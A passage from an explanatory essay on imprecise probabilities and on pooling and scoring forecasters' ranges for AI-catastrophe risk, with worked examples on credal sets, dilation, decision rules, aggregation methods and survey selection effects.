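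Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that any two goods can be ranked, which is hard to believe. In *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), Moss compares the two bets to a moral dilemma and argues that our conflicting intuitions about them support imprecise belief.

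Elga's corrected argument shows that people who use a range can end up worse off if they judge decisions one at a time, but not that using a range is irrational. A government with a wide range for AI risk might reject one policy because it is worthwhile only if the risk is high, and another because it is worthwhile only if the risk is low, without noticing that adopting both would be certain to improve things.

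### Evidence too thin for a number

The argument for keeping the range is that a belief should reflect how much evidence a person has as well as which way it points. Thin evidence is compatible with many probabilities, so choosing one means claiming to know more than the evidence shows. The statistician Peter Walley wrote in 1991 that when there is little evidence about a claim, beliefs about it should be indeterminate. The philosopher James M. Joyce called imprecise beliefs "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On this view, the range comes from limits in the evidence rather than in the person's reasoning, so more time to think or a faster computer wouldn't narrow it.

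Elga gives one of the best examples for the view he rejects. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? There are no statistics on such bags and no obvious symmetry to use, so estimates of 18, 54 and 91 percent seem equally hard to defend.

Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and nobody has tossed a second coin, which may be biased. Someone who uses single probabilities will probably give both a 50 percent chance of heads, although they know far more about the first. With a credal set, they can put the first at or near 50 percent and give the second the whole range from 0 to 100 percent.

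Defenders of single probabilities answer that the coins differ in how much the person's probability changes after a new toss. If the person begins by treating every possible bias as equally likely, one more toss that lands heads raises the probability of heads to 50.5 percent for the familiar coin, while a first toss that lands heads raises it to 67 percent for the unfamiliar one. The encyclopedia's objection is that this doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the familiar coin. That objection is good only if the preference is reasonable, and a defender of single probabilities can say that it is a mistake, because the bettor has no reason to think that either coin is more likely to win.

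The width of a range is an unreliable guide to how much evidence it is based on. Someone who hears two equally reliable witnesses say opposite things about a coin's bias has more evidence than before, but may still have a wide range. The same could be true of a forecaster who has read a lot about AI risk and found good arguments on both sides.

Very wide credal sets have another problem, which philosophers call belief inertia. A set that runs from 0 to 100 percent still does so after any ordinary evidence, because probabilities of 0 and 100 percent don't change and the ones in between still fill the range. If Geoffrey Hinton had seriously meant "naught to 100 percent" as a credal set, nothing he learned about AI could have changed it. A set of 10 to 90 percent can change. Evidence that is nine times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't would move the set to between 50 and 99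 percent. But the odds at the two ends would still be 81 times apart, because the evidence multiplies both by nine. To bring the ends closer together in odds, the strength of the evidence has to vary across the set, or the person needs a rule for discarding probabilities that led to bad predictions. The encyclopedia mentions such rules but says the details still need work.

### When learning widens the range

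The best-known objection to credal sets is dilation, in which learning something widens a person's range. The philosopher Roger White gave an example in 2010. Suppose a person's range for some claim is 10 to 90 percent. A friend who knows whether the claim is true writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend paints over the coin's original markings so that only the writing shows, then tosses the coin.

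Before looking, the person gives heads a probability of exactly 50 percent. If the coin lands with the claim face up, it has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so the probability of heads becomes the probability of the claim, 10 to 90 percent. If the denial lands face up, the coin has landed heads only if the claim is false, and the probability of that is also 10 to 90 percent. The person therefore knows in advance that looking at the coin will replace 50 percent with a range of 10 to 90 percent, whichever side lands up.

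White thought this violated the principle behind the averaging argument, that a person's belief today should match what they expect to believe later. By that principle, someone who is certain to hold a range of 10 to 90 percent after looking should hold it already.

The usual reply is to look at each probability in the credal set separately. Someone who is 90 percent sure of the claim will put heads at 90 percent if the claim lands face up and at 10 percent if its denial does. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 50 percent, as the principle requires. The same is true of every other probability in the set. White's objection seems to work because the range shows only its two ends, which are the same whichever side lands face up, even though the probability that is at the top in one case is at the bottom in the other. People who each had a precise but different opinion of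 the claim would also go from agreeing about heads to disagreeing after they saw the coin, and none of them would have reasoned badly.

This reply seems right, but it doesn't remove every problem with dilation. Free information never makes decisions worse on average for a person with a single probability, but it can for a person with a range. Suppose the person judges bets by their worst case and can pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Before looking at the coin, they should buy the ticket, because it is worth exactly 50 cents. After looking, they should refuse, because it might be worth only 10 cents. They would pay up to 5 cents to avoid looking, unless they could commit to buying the ticket anyway. Elga's correction mentions that the worst-case rule can require people to pay to avoid relevant information.

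Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation* considers changing how people update their credal sets, or ruling out the sets that dilate. In forecasting, a range may legitimately widen after a year of research, so an organiser shouldn't assume that the forecaster wasted the year.

### When the choice matters

Whether to reduce a range to one number matters only when the threshold for a decision lies inside the range. A precaution that costs 1 and averts a loss of 20 is worth paying for if the probability of the loss is above 1/20, or 5 percent. With a range of 10 to 90 percent, the precaution averts an expected loss of 2 to 18, which is more than it costs at any point in the range. Someone deciding whether to pay for it does not need to settle the argument between Elga and Joyce.

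If the loss is only 2, the threshold rises to 50 percent, which falls inside the range, so the best choice depends on where in the range the probability lies. Acting costs 1, while not acting has an expected cost of 0.2 if the probability is 10 percent and 1.8 if it is 90 percent. The decision-maker then needs a rule, and different rules give different answers. The Hurwicz rule in the table, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, averages the best and worst cases using a weight the decision-maker chooses.

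| Rule | Cost of acting | Cost of not acting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, with 10 and 90 percent equally likely | 1 | 1.0 | Either |
| Worst case | 1 | 1.8 | Act |
| Hurwicz, three quarters of the weight on the worst case | 1 | 1.4 | Act |
| Hurwicz, one quarter of the weight on the worst case | 1 | 0.6 | Don't act |

Averaging requires a view about how likely each end of the range is. If a forecaster's average is 30 percent instead of 50, the expected loss from not acting is 0.6, and the precaution isn't worth taking. The Hurwicz rule with a quarter of the weight on the worst case also gives 0.6, but that weight measures how cautious the decision-maker wants to be, so no evidence about AI could show that it was wrong.

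The worst-case rule needs no weights, but it depends entirely on the upper end of the range. If the forecaster had said 45 percent instead of 90, the worst expected loss from not acting would be 0.9, and doing nothing would be the better choice under the rule. Forecasters often choose the ends of their ranges casually, so an interviewer should question them hardest about whichever end the decision depends on.

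The result of the worst-case rule also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe ranges from 10% to 90%. Under the rule, a town that would lose 2 in the catastrophe should pay 1 to prevent it, because its expected loss could be as high as 1.8. An outsider with nothing at stake should refuse to pay 1 for a ticket worth 2 in a catastrophe, because the ticket's expected value could be as low as 0.2. The payment and the benefit are the same in both cases, so someone who used a single probability and cared only about average results would treat them alike. An analyst who uses the worst-case rule should therefore count everything the decision-maker stands to lose, not only what the precaution adds or saves.

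Singh and colleagues argue that the decision-maker should choose the rule, because forecasters can't resolve the indecision themselves without discarding some of the uncertainty they were supposed to report. They want forecasters and decision-makers to discuss the rule before the forecast, partly because theorems show that no scoring rule for ranges can be proper without such communication. Critics who oppose any use of these probabilities in policy wouldn't accept any of the rules, but a government that does nothing is still making a decision.

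### Cluelessness about the long term

Those examples assumed that the precaution works. People who want to improve the distant future often can't assume this, because an action may have large indirect effects in either direction. Suppose a precaution costs 1, the loss is again 20, and the precaution could cut the probability of catastrophe by up to 10 percentage points or raise it by up to 5. Its net benefit is then between −2 and 1. Knowing whether the total risk is 10 or 90 percent wouldn't help, because the decision depends on how much the precaution changes that risk.

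Some philosophers call this predicament cluelessness. It becomes severe when a decision-maker has a wide credal set and prefers one option to another only if it does better under every probability in the set. In 2020 the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued that this rule can't tell us whether to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, or the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Bednets save lives, but they might also affect population growth, and through it natural resources, wild animals, technology and the risk of extinction. On some plausible ways of weighing these effects, granting wishes does more good.

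Some people take this as a reason to reject credal sets. A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post that borrowed Elga's title, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, used his argument to dismiss a recent argument that people have no impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action to another, because that argument relies on imprecise probabilities. The post links to Elga's correction, but the correction weakens the case for dismissing the argument so quickly, since the two bets don't rule out every rule for ranges. A single probability would always produce a ranking of the two charities, but if a slight change in someone's guesses about population growth would reverse that ranking, it isn't much of a reason to give to one of them.

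Defenders of credal sets can reply that the trouble comes from trying to count every consequence for all time. The rule works well for ordinary aims, since on any sensible probability it is safer to use the pavement than to wander blindly in the road. When the rule can't rank two options by their total consequences, a person can still choose for other reasons, such as a duty to relieve suffering now. That is a reasonable way to choose a charity, but it helps less with a policy justified only by lowering the risk of a future catastrophe, because that justification fails if nobody can tell whether the policy lowers or raises the risk.

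### What a bare 50 percent hides

Even a forecaster who accepts the averaging argument shouldn't discard the range. Take the precaution that costs 1 and averts a loss of 2, and suppose the forecaster is equally likely to end up at 10 or 90 percent. At 50 percent, acting and not acting both have an expected cost of 1. Now suppose that research could reveal which of the two estimates is right before the decision. If the answer is 10 percent, the decision-maker skips the precaution, at an expected cost of 0.2. If it is 90 percent, they pay 1 for the precaution. The average is

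0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6

The research therefore cuts the expected cost from 1 to 0.6, so the decision-maker should be willing to pay up to 0.4 for it. They couldn't have worked this out from "50 percent" alone, because a forecaster who expected to stay at 50 percent whatever the research found could have given the same figure. In that case, the research would be worth nothing.

Real research is rarely this conclusive. If a study pointed to the right estimate four times out of five, the forecaster would move to 74 percent after one result and 26 percent after the other. The expected cost would be 0.76, and the study would be worth 0.24.

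A wide range doesn't always make research valuable. When the loss is 20, the decision-maker should take the precaution whether the probability is 10 percent or 90 percent, so finding out which is right wouldn't change the decision. They should act at once and spend the research money on something else.

Waiting for results can also make the precaution more expensive. In the case where the loss is 2, suppose the precaution costs 1.8 by the time the research is finished. If the probability turns out to be 90 percent, the decision-maker faces an expected cost of 1.8 with or without the precaution. If it turns out to be 10 percent, the expected cost is still 0.2. The average is back to 1, so they gain nothing by waiting, even if the research is free.

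## Combining ranges from several forecasters

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities or ranges into one. The choice of method can change the result severalfold, even when everyone answered the same question.

### Three ways to pool single probabilities

Suppose a safety researcher puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50 percent, a superforecaster puts it at 0.3 percent and an economist puts it at 10 percent. The obvious way to pool these is the arithmetic mean:

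(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

This gives 20.1 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 10 percent. Another popular method is the geometric mean of the odds. The organiser converts each probability to its odds *o*, multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result *O* back to a probability:

*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

pooled probability = *O* / (1 + *O*)

The three odds are 1, 0.003 and 0.111. The cube root of their product is 0.069, which is a probability of 6.5 percent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so people often call this method averaging log odds.

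The methods differ most in how they treat extreme answers. The table changes only the superforecaster's answer.

| Superforecaster's answer | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 20.1% | 10% | 6.5% |
| 0.003% | 20.0% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 0% | 20.0% | 10% | 0% |

The last row shows a practical problem. If Jensen Huang joined a panel and repeated his estimate of zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other forecasters estimated.

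The mean makes sense if one forecaster has the right probability, the others have nothing to add, and the organiser can't tell which one to believe. A ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens would then be worth 50 cents, 0.3 cents or 10 cents with equal probability, so its average value would be 20.1 cents. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean on this ground. The mean also gets a better Brier score than a randomly chosen forecaster would on average. In this example the difference is 0.046, whether or not the catastrophe happens.

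The post's main objection to the geometric mean of odds is that the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100 percent. Suppose exactly one of three things must happen, and three experts each give 50 percent to a different one and 25 percent to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5 percent, or 97.5 percent in total. A commenter suggested scaling the results up to 100 percent, but then the pooled probability of one outcome would depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

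One advantage of the geometric mean of the odds is that it triples if news triples every forecaster's odds. The mean of the three probabilities would rise from 20.1 to 33.6 percent, which only doubles the corresponding odds. The geometric mean also gives more influence to forecasters with very low or very high probabilities, which helps if they know more. Another commenter simulated experts who look at the same growing body of evidence at different times. Those who look later tend to have more extreme probabilities and better grounds for them, and the geometric mean beat the mean of the probabilities across a wide range of settings.

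A lottery example from the same discussion shows how badly the mean can fail. Nine people say that a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and the tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which is absurd, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 20 million. But the same ten answers could be about the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. The tenth person might be the only one who has looked up the sequence and found that it belongs to the virus that causes Covid-19. An organiser who sees only the numbers can't tell whether the tenth person is wrong or better informed.

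The median works well when forecasters are as likely to guess too high as too low and a few may be wildly wrong. It doesn't depend on how far away the other answers are. With only three forecasters, taking the median amounts to using the economist's answer alone.

The geometric mean has been slightly more accurate than the median or the mean on questions that have resolved. Over 899 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average Brier score was 0.116, against 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean, when recent forecasts were given more weight. Without this weighting the scores were 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138, so favoring recent forecasts mattered about twice as much as the choice of formula. Lists of public p(doom) figures tend not to adjust for the age of a forecast. They still include 5 to 50 percent for Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, from a 2011 interview.

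### Pushing the result away from the starting point

The mean, median and geometric mean all fall between the lowest and highest forecasts, which is too cautious if the forecasters have different evidence. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each see a different toss. An expert who sees heads should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. If both see heads, all three methods give 2/3, but someone who knew about both tosses would say 3/4.

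Forecasters call the correction for this extremizing. The usual formula raises the odds of the pooled probability *p* to a power *a*:

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why values of *a* above 1 improved pooled forecasts of international events. Forecasters who know that they lack some of the evidence move their estimates towards 50 percent. Pooling preserves this caution even though the group has more evidence than any one member. Errors also pull the mean away from the ends of the scale. If the right answer is 99 percent, a forecaster can be at most one point too high but may be 99 points too low.

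*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a method that averages log odds and then extremizes the result. The method outperformed several widely used ones on forecasts that more than 1,300 people made about 69 geopolitical events. But extremizing can also make a forecast worse. Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best value of *a* was below 1, presumably because the forecasters were already much too confident.

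The formula also assumes that people start from 50 percent and stay too close to it. Few people who forecast human extinction start there. With *a* at 2.5, the value Baron and colleagues use to illustrate the formula, the three forecasters' 6.5 percent would become 0.13 percent, which is lower than any of them said.

Neyman and Roughgarden instead push the mean *m* away from the prior, the probability that everyone would have given before seeing their own evidence:

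*m* + (*d* − 1)(*m* − prior)

The factor *d* is 1.29 for two forecasters and 1.42 for three, and approaches 1.73 for large panels. The rule was derived for forecasts of quantities, but it can also be applied to log odds. On the Metaculus questions, pushing forecasts away from 50 percent gave a Brier score of 0.111. Pushing them away from 36 percent, the share of questions that resolved "yes", gave 0.106, though nobody could have known that share in advance.

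For a catastrophe there is no such share to use, and the result depends heavily on the prior. Pushing the average log odds of our three forecasters away from 50 percent gives 2.2 percent, while pushing them away from 1 percent gives 13 percent. An organiser who extremizes p(doom) figures is therefore mostly adding their own opinion.

How far to push also depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Neyman and Roughgarden chose *d* to do well in the worst case, assuming that each extra forecaster adds less than the one before. With three forecasters, their rule guarantees at least 60 percent of the improvement over the prior that someone with everybody's evidence could achieve. The plain mean guarantees 52 percent, and picking one forecaster at random guarantees 33 percent. If everyone has the same evidence, it is best not to push at all. People who forecast AI risk have mostly read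 the same arguments and often one another's estimates, which is a reason to push very little.

Sometimes no formula based on the forecasts alone can recover what the forecasters know together. Suppose two experts each see the result of a different fair coin flip, and an event happens if the results differ. Each expert can only forecast 50 percent, although together they know whether the event happens.

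Good calibration doesn't solve the problem either. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) gives an example in which two experts forecast rain over a period divided into three equal parts. One puts the chance of rain at 1/3 in the first two parts and 2/3 in the last. The other puts it at 2/3 in the first part and 1/3 in the last two. If both are perfectly calibrated, it rains on two thirds of the days in the first and last parts and never in the middle. Yet both experts say 1/3 for the middle part, so every ordinary pooling method also gives 1/3. The organiser can work out the true frequencies here only from the whole record, and in other cases even the whole record leaves several answers possible.

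### Weights earned on test questions

An organiser who has test results for the forecasters can give the better ones more influence. The weighted mean is

*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

where the weights add up to 1. In Cooke's method, the weights come from the experts' scores on test questions. If the economist earned half the weight and the other two a quarter each, the mean would fall from 20.1 to 17.6 percent. The geometric mean can use the same weights as exponents on the odds, and would rise from 6.5 to 7.2 percent.

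Han and Budescu (2019), in *A universal method for evaluating the quality of aggregators*, cite a study in which weighting people by their past contribution to the group's accuracy beat a simple mean by 28 percent. For p(doom), the weights would have to be based on forecasts about other questions. Weighting also can't correct a panel whose members all err in the same direction, as 18 of the 20 ice-sheet experts did on one question.

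### Five ways to pool the same ranges

Now suppose the researcher's range is 10 to 90 percent, the superforecaster's is 0.1 to 1 percent and the economist's is 5 to 20 percent.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Lowest lower figure to highest upper figure | 0.1 to 90% |
| Overlap | Values that lie in every range | None |
| Mean of the ends | Averages the lower figures and the upper figures separately | 5 to 37% |
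| Geometric mean of the ends | Does the same with odds | 1.8 to 22% |
| Median of the ends | Middle lower figure to middle upper figure | 5 to 20% |

If all three ranges are credal sets, the envelope suits an organiser who doesn't want to dismiss anyone's opinion. But it never shrinks as more people join, so a large panel will usually produce a range close to 0 to 100 percent. It can also include values that none of the forecasters accepts, such as 3 percent in this example.

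Taking the overlap makes sense only if every forecaster's range contains the answer. Since no value lies in all three ranges, at least one forecaster must be wrong, or they must have understood the question differently. The organiser should find out which before pooling the ranges.

Averaging the ends of the ranges is a compromise. If we pick any probability from each of the three ranges, the mean lies between 5 and 37 percent. The averaged ends can also be read as prices. If the three people shared a $1 ticket equally and each paid their top price for a third of it, they would pay 5 cents in total, and they would sell it for 37 cents. Someone who prefers to average odds can use the geometric mean of the ends in the same way, and the median protects the result against one very wide or unusual range.

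### The meaning of the ranges comes first

If the ranges show how far each person's best guess might move, the organiser should ask for the best guesses and pool those. Averaging the ends of the ranges would overstate how far the pooled estimate is likely to move, because people may change their minds in opposite directions. Suppose two forecasters are both at 50 percent, and each is equally likely to end up at 10 or 90 percent. If they move independently, their mean has a one in four chance of ending at 10 percent, a one in four chance of ending at 90, and an even chance of staying at 50. If the same news will move them both in the same direction, the mean is certain to end at 10 or 90.

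When the ends of a forecaster's range are the risks in two scenarios, the organiser should first combine them into one overall probability, using that forecaster's own estimate of how likely each scenario is. Pooling the scenario probabilities and the risks separately can give a different result. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if there is a race to build advanced AI. One forecaster gives the race a 90 percent chance and the catastrophe a 90 percent chance if the race happens, or 81 percent overall. Another gives 10 percent for both, or 1 percent overall. The mean of their overall probabilities is 41 percent. If the organiser averages the parts first, both averages are 50 percent and the overall risk is 25 percent.

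A floor such as "more than 10 percent" can't go into a mean, but it can sometimes go into a median. If five people answer 1 percent, 5 percent, 8 percent, "more than 10" and "more than 50", the median is 8 percent whatever exact probabilities the last two have in mind.

Ranges with different meanings shouldn't be pooled. If the researcher's 10 and 90 percent are the risks with and without a slowdown, while the economist's 5 and 20 percent are the lowest and highest overall probabilities that seem plausible, the mean of their lower figures is 7.5 percent. That mean isn't a usable estimate of either quantity, because it mixes the risk given a slowdown with the lowest plausible overall risk.

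### What experiments on intervals have found

Researchers can test methods for pooling intervals by counting how often the pooled interval contains the true value. The psychologists Saemi Park and David Budescu did this with existing data in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*. In the largest data set, 33 traders at a German bank and 62 students had given 90 percent intervals for quantities such as the length of the Orinoco River. Individual intervals contained the true value 33 percent of the time on general knowledge and 22 percent of the time on economics and finance. Park and Budescu randomly sorted the participants into groups of up to 64, repeated this 100 times, and pooled each group's intervals in several ways.

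Averaging the ends helped only a little, because the average of many narrow intervals is still narrow. Taking the median of the ends also gave intervals that were far too narrow. The envelope contained nearly every true value in large groups, but was often too wide to be useful. The best compromise was a new rule that sets the range from the lower quartile of the lower ends to the upper quartile of the upper ends. Groups of four were enough to get most of the benefit.

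The quartile rule did well again on 80 percent intervals from 25 students. In groups of eight, its intervals contained the true value 81.5 percent of the time, while the mean and median of the endpoints never got above 65 percent. The median did better when business students forecast share prices. Their 90 percent intervals already contained the true price 82 percent of the time, and the quartile rule made them too wide. Park and Budescu suggest the quartile rule for very overconfident panels, the median for slightly overconfident ones and the envelope for very small groups.

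Before publishing *Combining Interval Forecasts* in 2017, Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler tested several of these methods on 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage firm. The analysts gave 90 percent intervals for five quantities, one, two and three months ahead. With groups of 20 analysts, the envelope contained almost every true value, while intervals built from the mean or median of the analysts' endpoints were still too narrow. Averaging the analysts' probabilities instead of their endpoints reduced overconfidence a good deal.

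Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can give a narrower range than averaging their probabilities. Suppose one expert's 80 percent interval for when AI will match human workers is 2030 to 2040, and another's is 2050 to 2070. Averaging the ends gives 2040 to 2055, although the first expert sees only a 10 percent chance of a date after 2040 and the second only a 10 percent chance of one before 2050. To average probabilities, the organiser averages the two experts' probabilities that AI will have matched human workers by each year, then finds the years when this average passes 10 and 90 percent. If both experts' forecasts follow bell curves, the result is 2032 to 2067. This interval is wider because it includes the disagreement between the experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty.

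Averaging the ends of forecasters' ranges is a way of averaging quantiles (values such as the 10th or 90th percentile). In *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl and colleagues showed that averaging quantiles gives a forecast with the same mean as averaging probabilities, but always a narrower range. They argue that the narrower forecast can still be better, even when averaging probabilities already gives an overconfident one.

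The evidence from expert panels is mostly against averaging quantiles. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, compared the methods on 49 studies. Averaging quantiles failed a test of accuracy at the 5 percent level in 28 of them. Averaging probabilities with equal weights failed in only 2, about as many as expected by chance, and weighting experts by their test results failed in 3. The IDEA protocol usually averages the ends of experts' intervals, so organisers who use it for quantities should check that the result isn't too narrow.

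Averaging probabilities works well partly because it widens the forecast, which offsets most experts' tendency to give intervals that are too narrow. If the experts were well calibrated, averaging would make the forecast too wide. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that taking the median of the probabilities gives better calibration than taking the mean when experts are independent and well calibrated, but few panels meet both conditions.

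None of these experiments tested ranges for the probability of a single event, and counting hits couldn't test them. The share-price study collected lower and upper bounds for the probability that each of 40 shares would end above $20, but Han and Budescu left them out of their reanalysis. The choice among the five methods for ranges therefore depends on what the ranges mean, because there is little evidence about which method works best.

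### One survey, two headlines

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4 percent and the median was 5 percent. The difference shows how much a single summary figure can leave out.

Half the respondents gave 5 percent or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 23.8 percent to bring the mean up to 14.4. Reporting only the median of 5 percent hides those higher answers, while the mean is well above every answer in the lower half. The choice between them can change a decision. A precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking if the chance of that loss is 14.4 percent, but not if it is 5 percent.

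The median suits a reader who wants to know what a typical researcher thinks, and the mean suits one who regards every respondent as equally likely to be right and wants to calculate an expected loss. The geometric mean of odds would be awkward here, because a single answer of 0 would make the result 0. Removing the zeros would discard the most confident sceptics' answers, and replacing them with 0.1 percent would give a quite different result from replacing them with 0.0001 percent.

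Pooling also can't correct inconsistent answers. The same survey asked for the probability of extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, and of the same outcomes caused by people's inability to control AI. The second case is a subset of the first, so it can't be more probable, but its pooled probability was higher.

### When opinion falls into camps

The mean and median don't show whether opinions are spread out evenly or fall into separate groups. If 60 percent of a panel said 5 percent and everyone else said 28.5 percent, the mean (14.4 percent) and median (5 percent) would match those of the 2023 survey, though nobody would have given an answer near the mean. Only the individual answers would show this, and readers can't see them unless the organiser publishes them.

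In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts' median was 3 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. If everyone had given their group's median, a panel with two experts for every superforecaster would have had a mean of 2.1 percent. With two superforecasters for every expert, it would have been 1.3 percent. The median would have moved much further, from 3 percent to 0.38. When opinion is split like this, the median simply follows the majority, and the organiser decides who is in the majority by sending out the invitations. (The real groups overlapped, since a quarter of the experts gave 0.25 percent or less.)

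If few forecasters gave answers close to the pooled figure, and a modest change in who took part would move it a long way, the organiser should instead publish a figure for each group and explain what the groups disagree about. A government that needs one number can still combine these figures. For example, if it thinks the two groups in the tournament are equally likely to be right, it can average 3 and 0.38 percent and act on 1.7 percent. But that average depends on the government's judgement about whom to trust, so it would be misleading to call it "what forecasters think".

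One alternative is to give each camp or profession a weight, so that a large group can't outvote a small one just by having more members. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) describes a method that does this. On 11 test questions, all the experts gave 90 percent intervals that were too narrow, while the pooled intervals were much wider and better calibrated. Someone still has to decide how to divide the experts into groups and how much weight each group deserves.

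A minority of forecasters may know something that the majority doesn't. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) presents a method that looks for such a minority by checking whether the forecasts are lopsided, and reports that it improved predictions on a large set of geopolitical and general-knowledge questions. Researchers could measure the improvement because those questions had known answers. AI risk forecasts include one minority above 90 percent and another below 0.01 percent, and no outcome has yet shown which is better informed.

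### Who answered

Every method so far pools only the answers the organiser received, and the people who reply may hold different views from those who don't. Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 researchers, half of whom put the risk at 20 percent and half at 2 percent, so that the mean across everyone invited is 11 percent. If 30 percent of the more worried group reply but only 10 percent of the others do, the organiser receives 150 answers of 20 percent and 50 answers of 2 percent, and the mean is 15.5 percent. Inviting 100,000 people at the same response rates would make the estimate look more precise without reducing this error.

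The error could also go the other way, for example if worried people avoid putting numbers on extinction. The organiser can check by comparing the answers of people who replied at once with those of people who needed reminders, or by paying a random sample of those who didn't reply to answer a single question. Weighting the answers by country or seniority helps only if, within each group, the people who replied resemble those who didn't.

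Lists of public p(doom) figures have a worse selection problem, because nobody drew a sample. People are listed because they gave a number to a journalist or posted one online, and campaigners who think the risk is very high have more reason to do this than researchers who rarely think about it. The average of such a list therefore mainly reflects who chooses to give a number publicly. Forecasting sites have a similar problem, since users choose their own questions and people who worry about extinction are more likely to answer questions about it. Some users have also joked about betting low on extinction, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

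Selection can affect a survey of AI researchers even before invitations go out. Researchers may be unusually well informed about the technology, but people who thought it would end in catastrophe may have avoided the field, and people who thought it would never be important may have left. Even a survey of everyone in the field would miss both groups.

### Choosing a method

The table assumes that everyone answered the same question and that the organiser knows what their answers mean.

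| What the organiser has | What to do |
|---|---|
| Single probabilities, with no idea who is right | Use the mean, especially to calculate expected losses |
| Single probabilities from careful forecasters, none of them 0 or 100% | Use the geometric mean of odds |
| Answers that may include careless or joking ones | Use the median |
| Forecasters with different evidence, a known starting point and a record of excessive caution | Extremize, by an amount that worked on past questions |
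| Results on relevant test questions | Weight the forecasters by their results |
| Credal sets | Use the envelope to keep every opinion, or average the ends for a compromise |
| Best guesses with plausible ranges around them | Pool the best guesses and list the ranges separately |
| Intervals for a date or cost | Average the probabilities, or use the quartile rule if only the ends are available |
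| Separate camps, or ranges with different meanings | Don't pool |

The organiser should choose the method for combining forecasts before seeing the answers. The same three forecasts can give 20.1, 10 or 6.5 percent depending on the method, so anyone who chooses afterwards can pick the result they prefer.

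## Scoring a range once the outcome is known

An organiser who wants to know whose forecasts were good can use a scoring rule that works well for intervals given for a date or a cost. Proofs show that no ordinary scoring rule can do this for ranges given for the probability of a single event.

### Intervals for quantities

Suppose a forecaster gives an interval from *l* to *u* and is 1 − *α* confident that it contains the true value. The interval score is

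(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × *d*

where *d* is how far outside the interval the true value falls, or zero if it falls inside. Lower scores are better. At 80 percent confidence *α* is 0.2, so each unit of a miss costs 10. The table scores two 80 percent intervals for a year's losses from cybercrime, in billions of dollars.

| Actual losses | Score of "30 to 70" | Score of "40 to 55" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 15 |
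| 60 | 40 | 65 |
| 75 | 90 | 215 |

The rule encourages honesty because it penalizes a miss ten times as heavily as the same amount of width. Raising the upper end by $1 billion always adds 1 to the score, but it takes 10 off the penalty for a miss if losses turn out to be higher still. Raising it therefore lowers the expected score, which is an improvement, as long as the forecaster sees more than a 10 percent chance of losses above the upper end. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so the best interval leaves a 10 percent chance on each side.

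*Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) describes how the Delphi group used the score on a large scale during the Covid-19 pandemic. The group collected intervals for cases, hospital admissions and deaths from modelling teams around the world, scored them at several confidence levels and averaged the results. By November 2021 it was combining only the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks, and giving the better ones more weight.

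The formula works badly for a single event because the true value can only be 1 or 0. At 80 percent confidence, a range of 10 to 90 percent has a width of 0.8 and misses by 0.1 whatever happens, so it always scores 1.8. A range of 0 to 100 percent can't miss and always scores 1. Anyone whose probability is between 10 and 90 percent therefore does best by reporting 0 to 100, and anyone below 10 percent does best by reporting 0 to 0. Those are sensible 80 percent intervals for the outcome, but they give almost no information about the probability.

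### Four simple rules that fail

The organiser could instead convert the range into a Brier score in one of several obvious ways. All the reports in the table are centred on 50 percent, so each scores the same whether or not the event happens.

| What the organiser scores | 50% | 49 to 51% | 10 to 90% | 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The midpoint | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The end nearer the outcome | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0 |
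| The end farther from the outcome | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 1 |
| The average of both ends' scores | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

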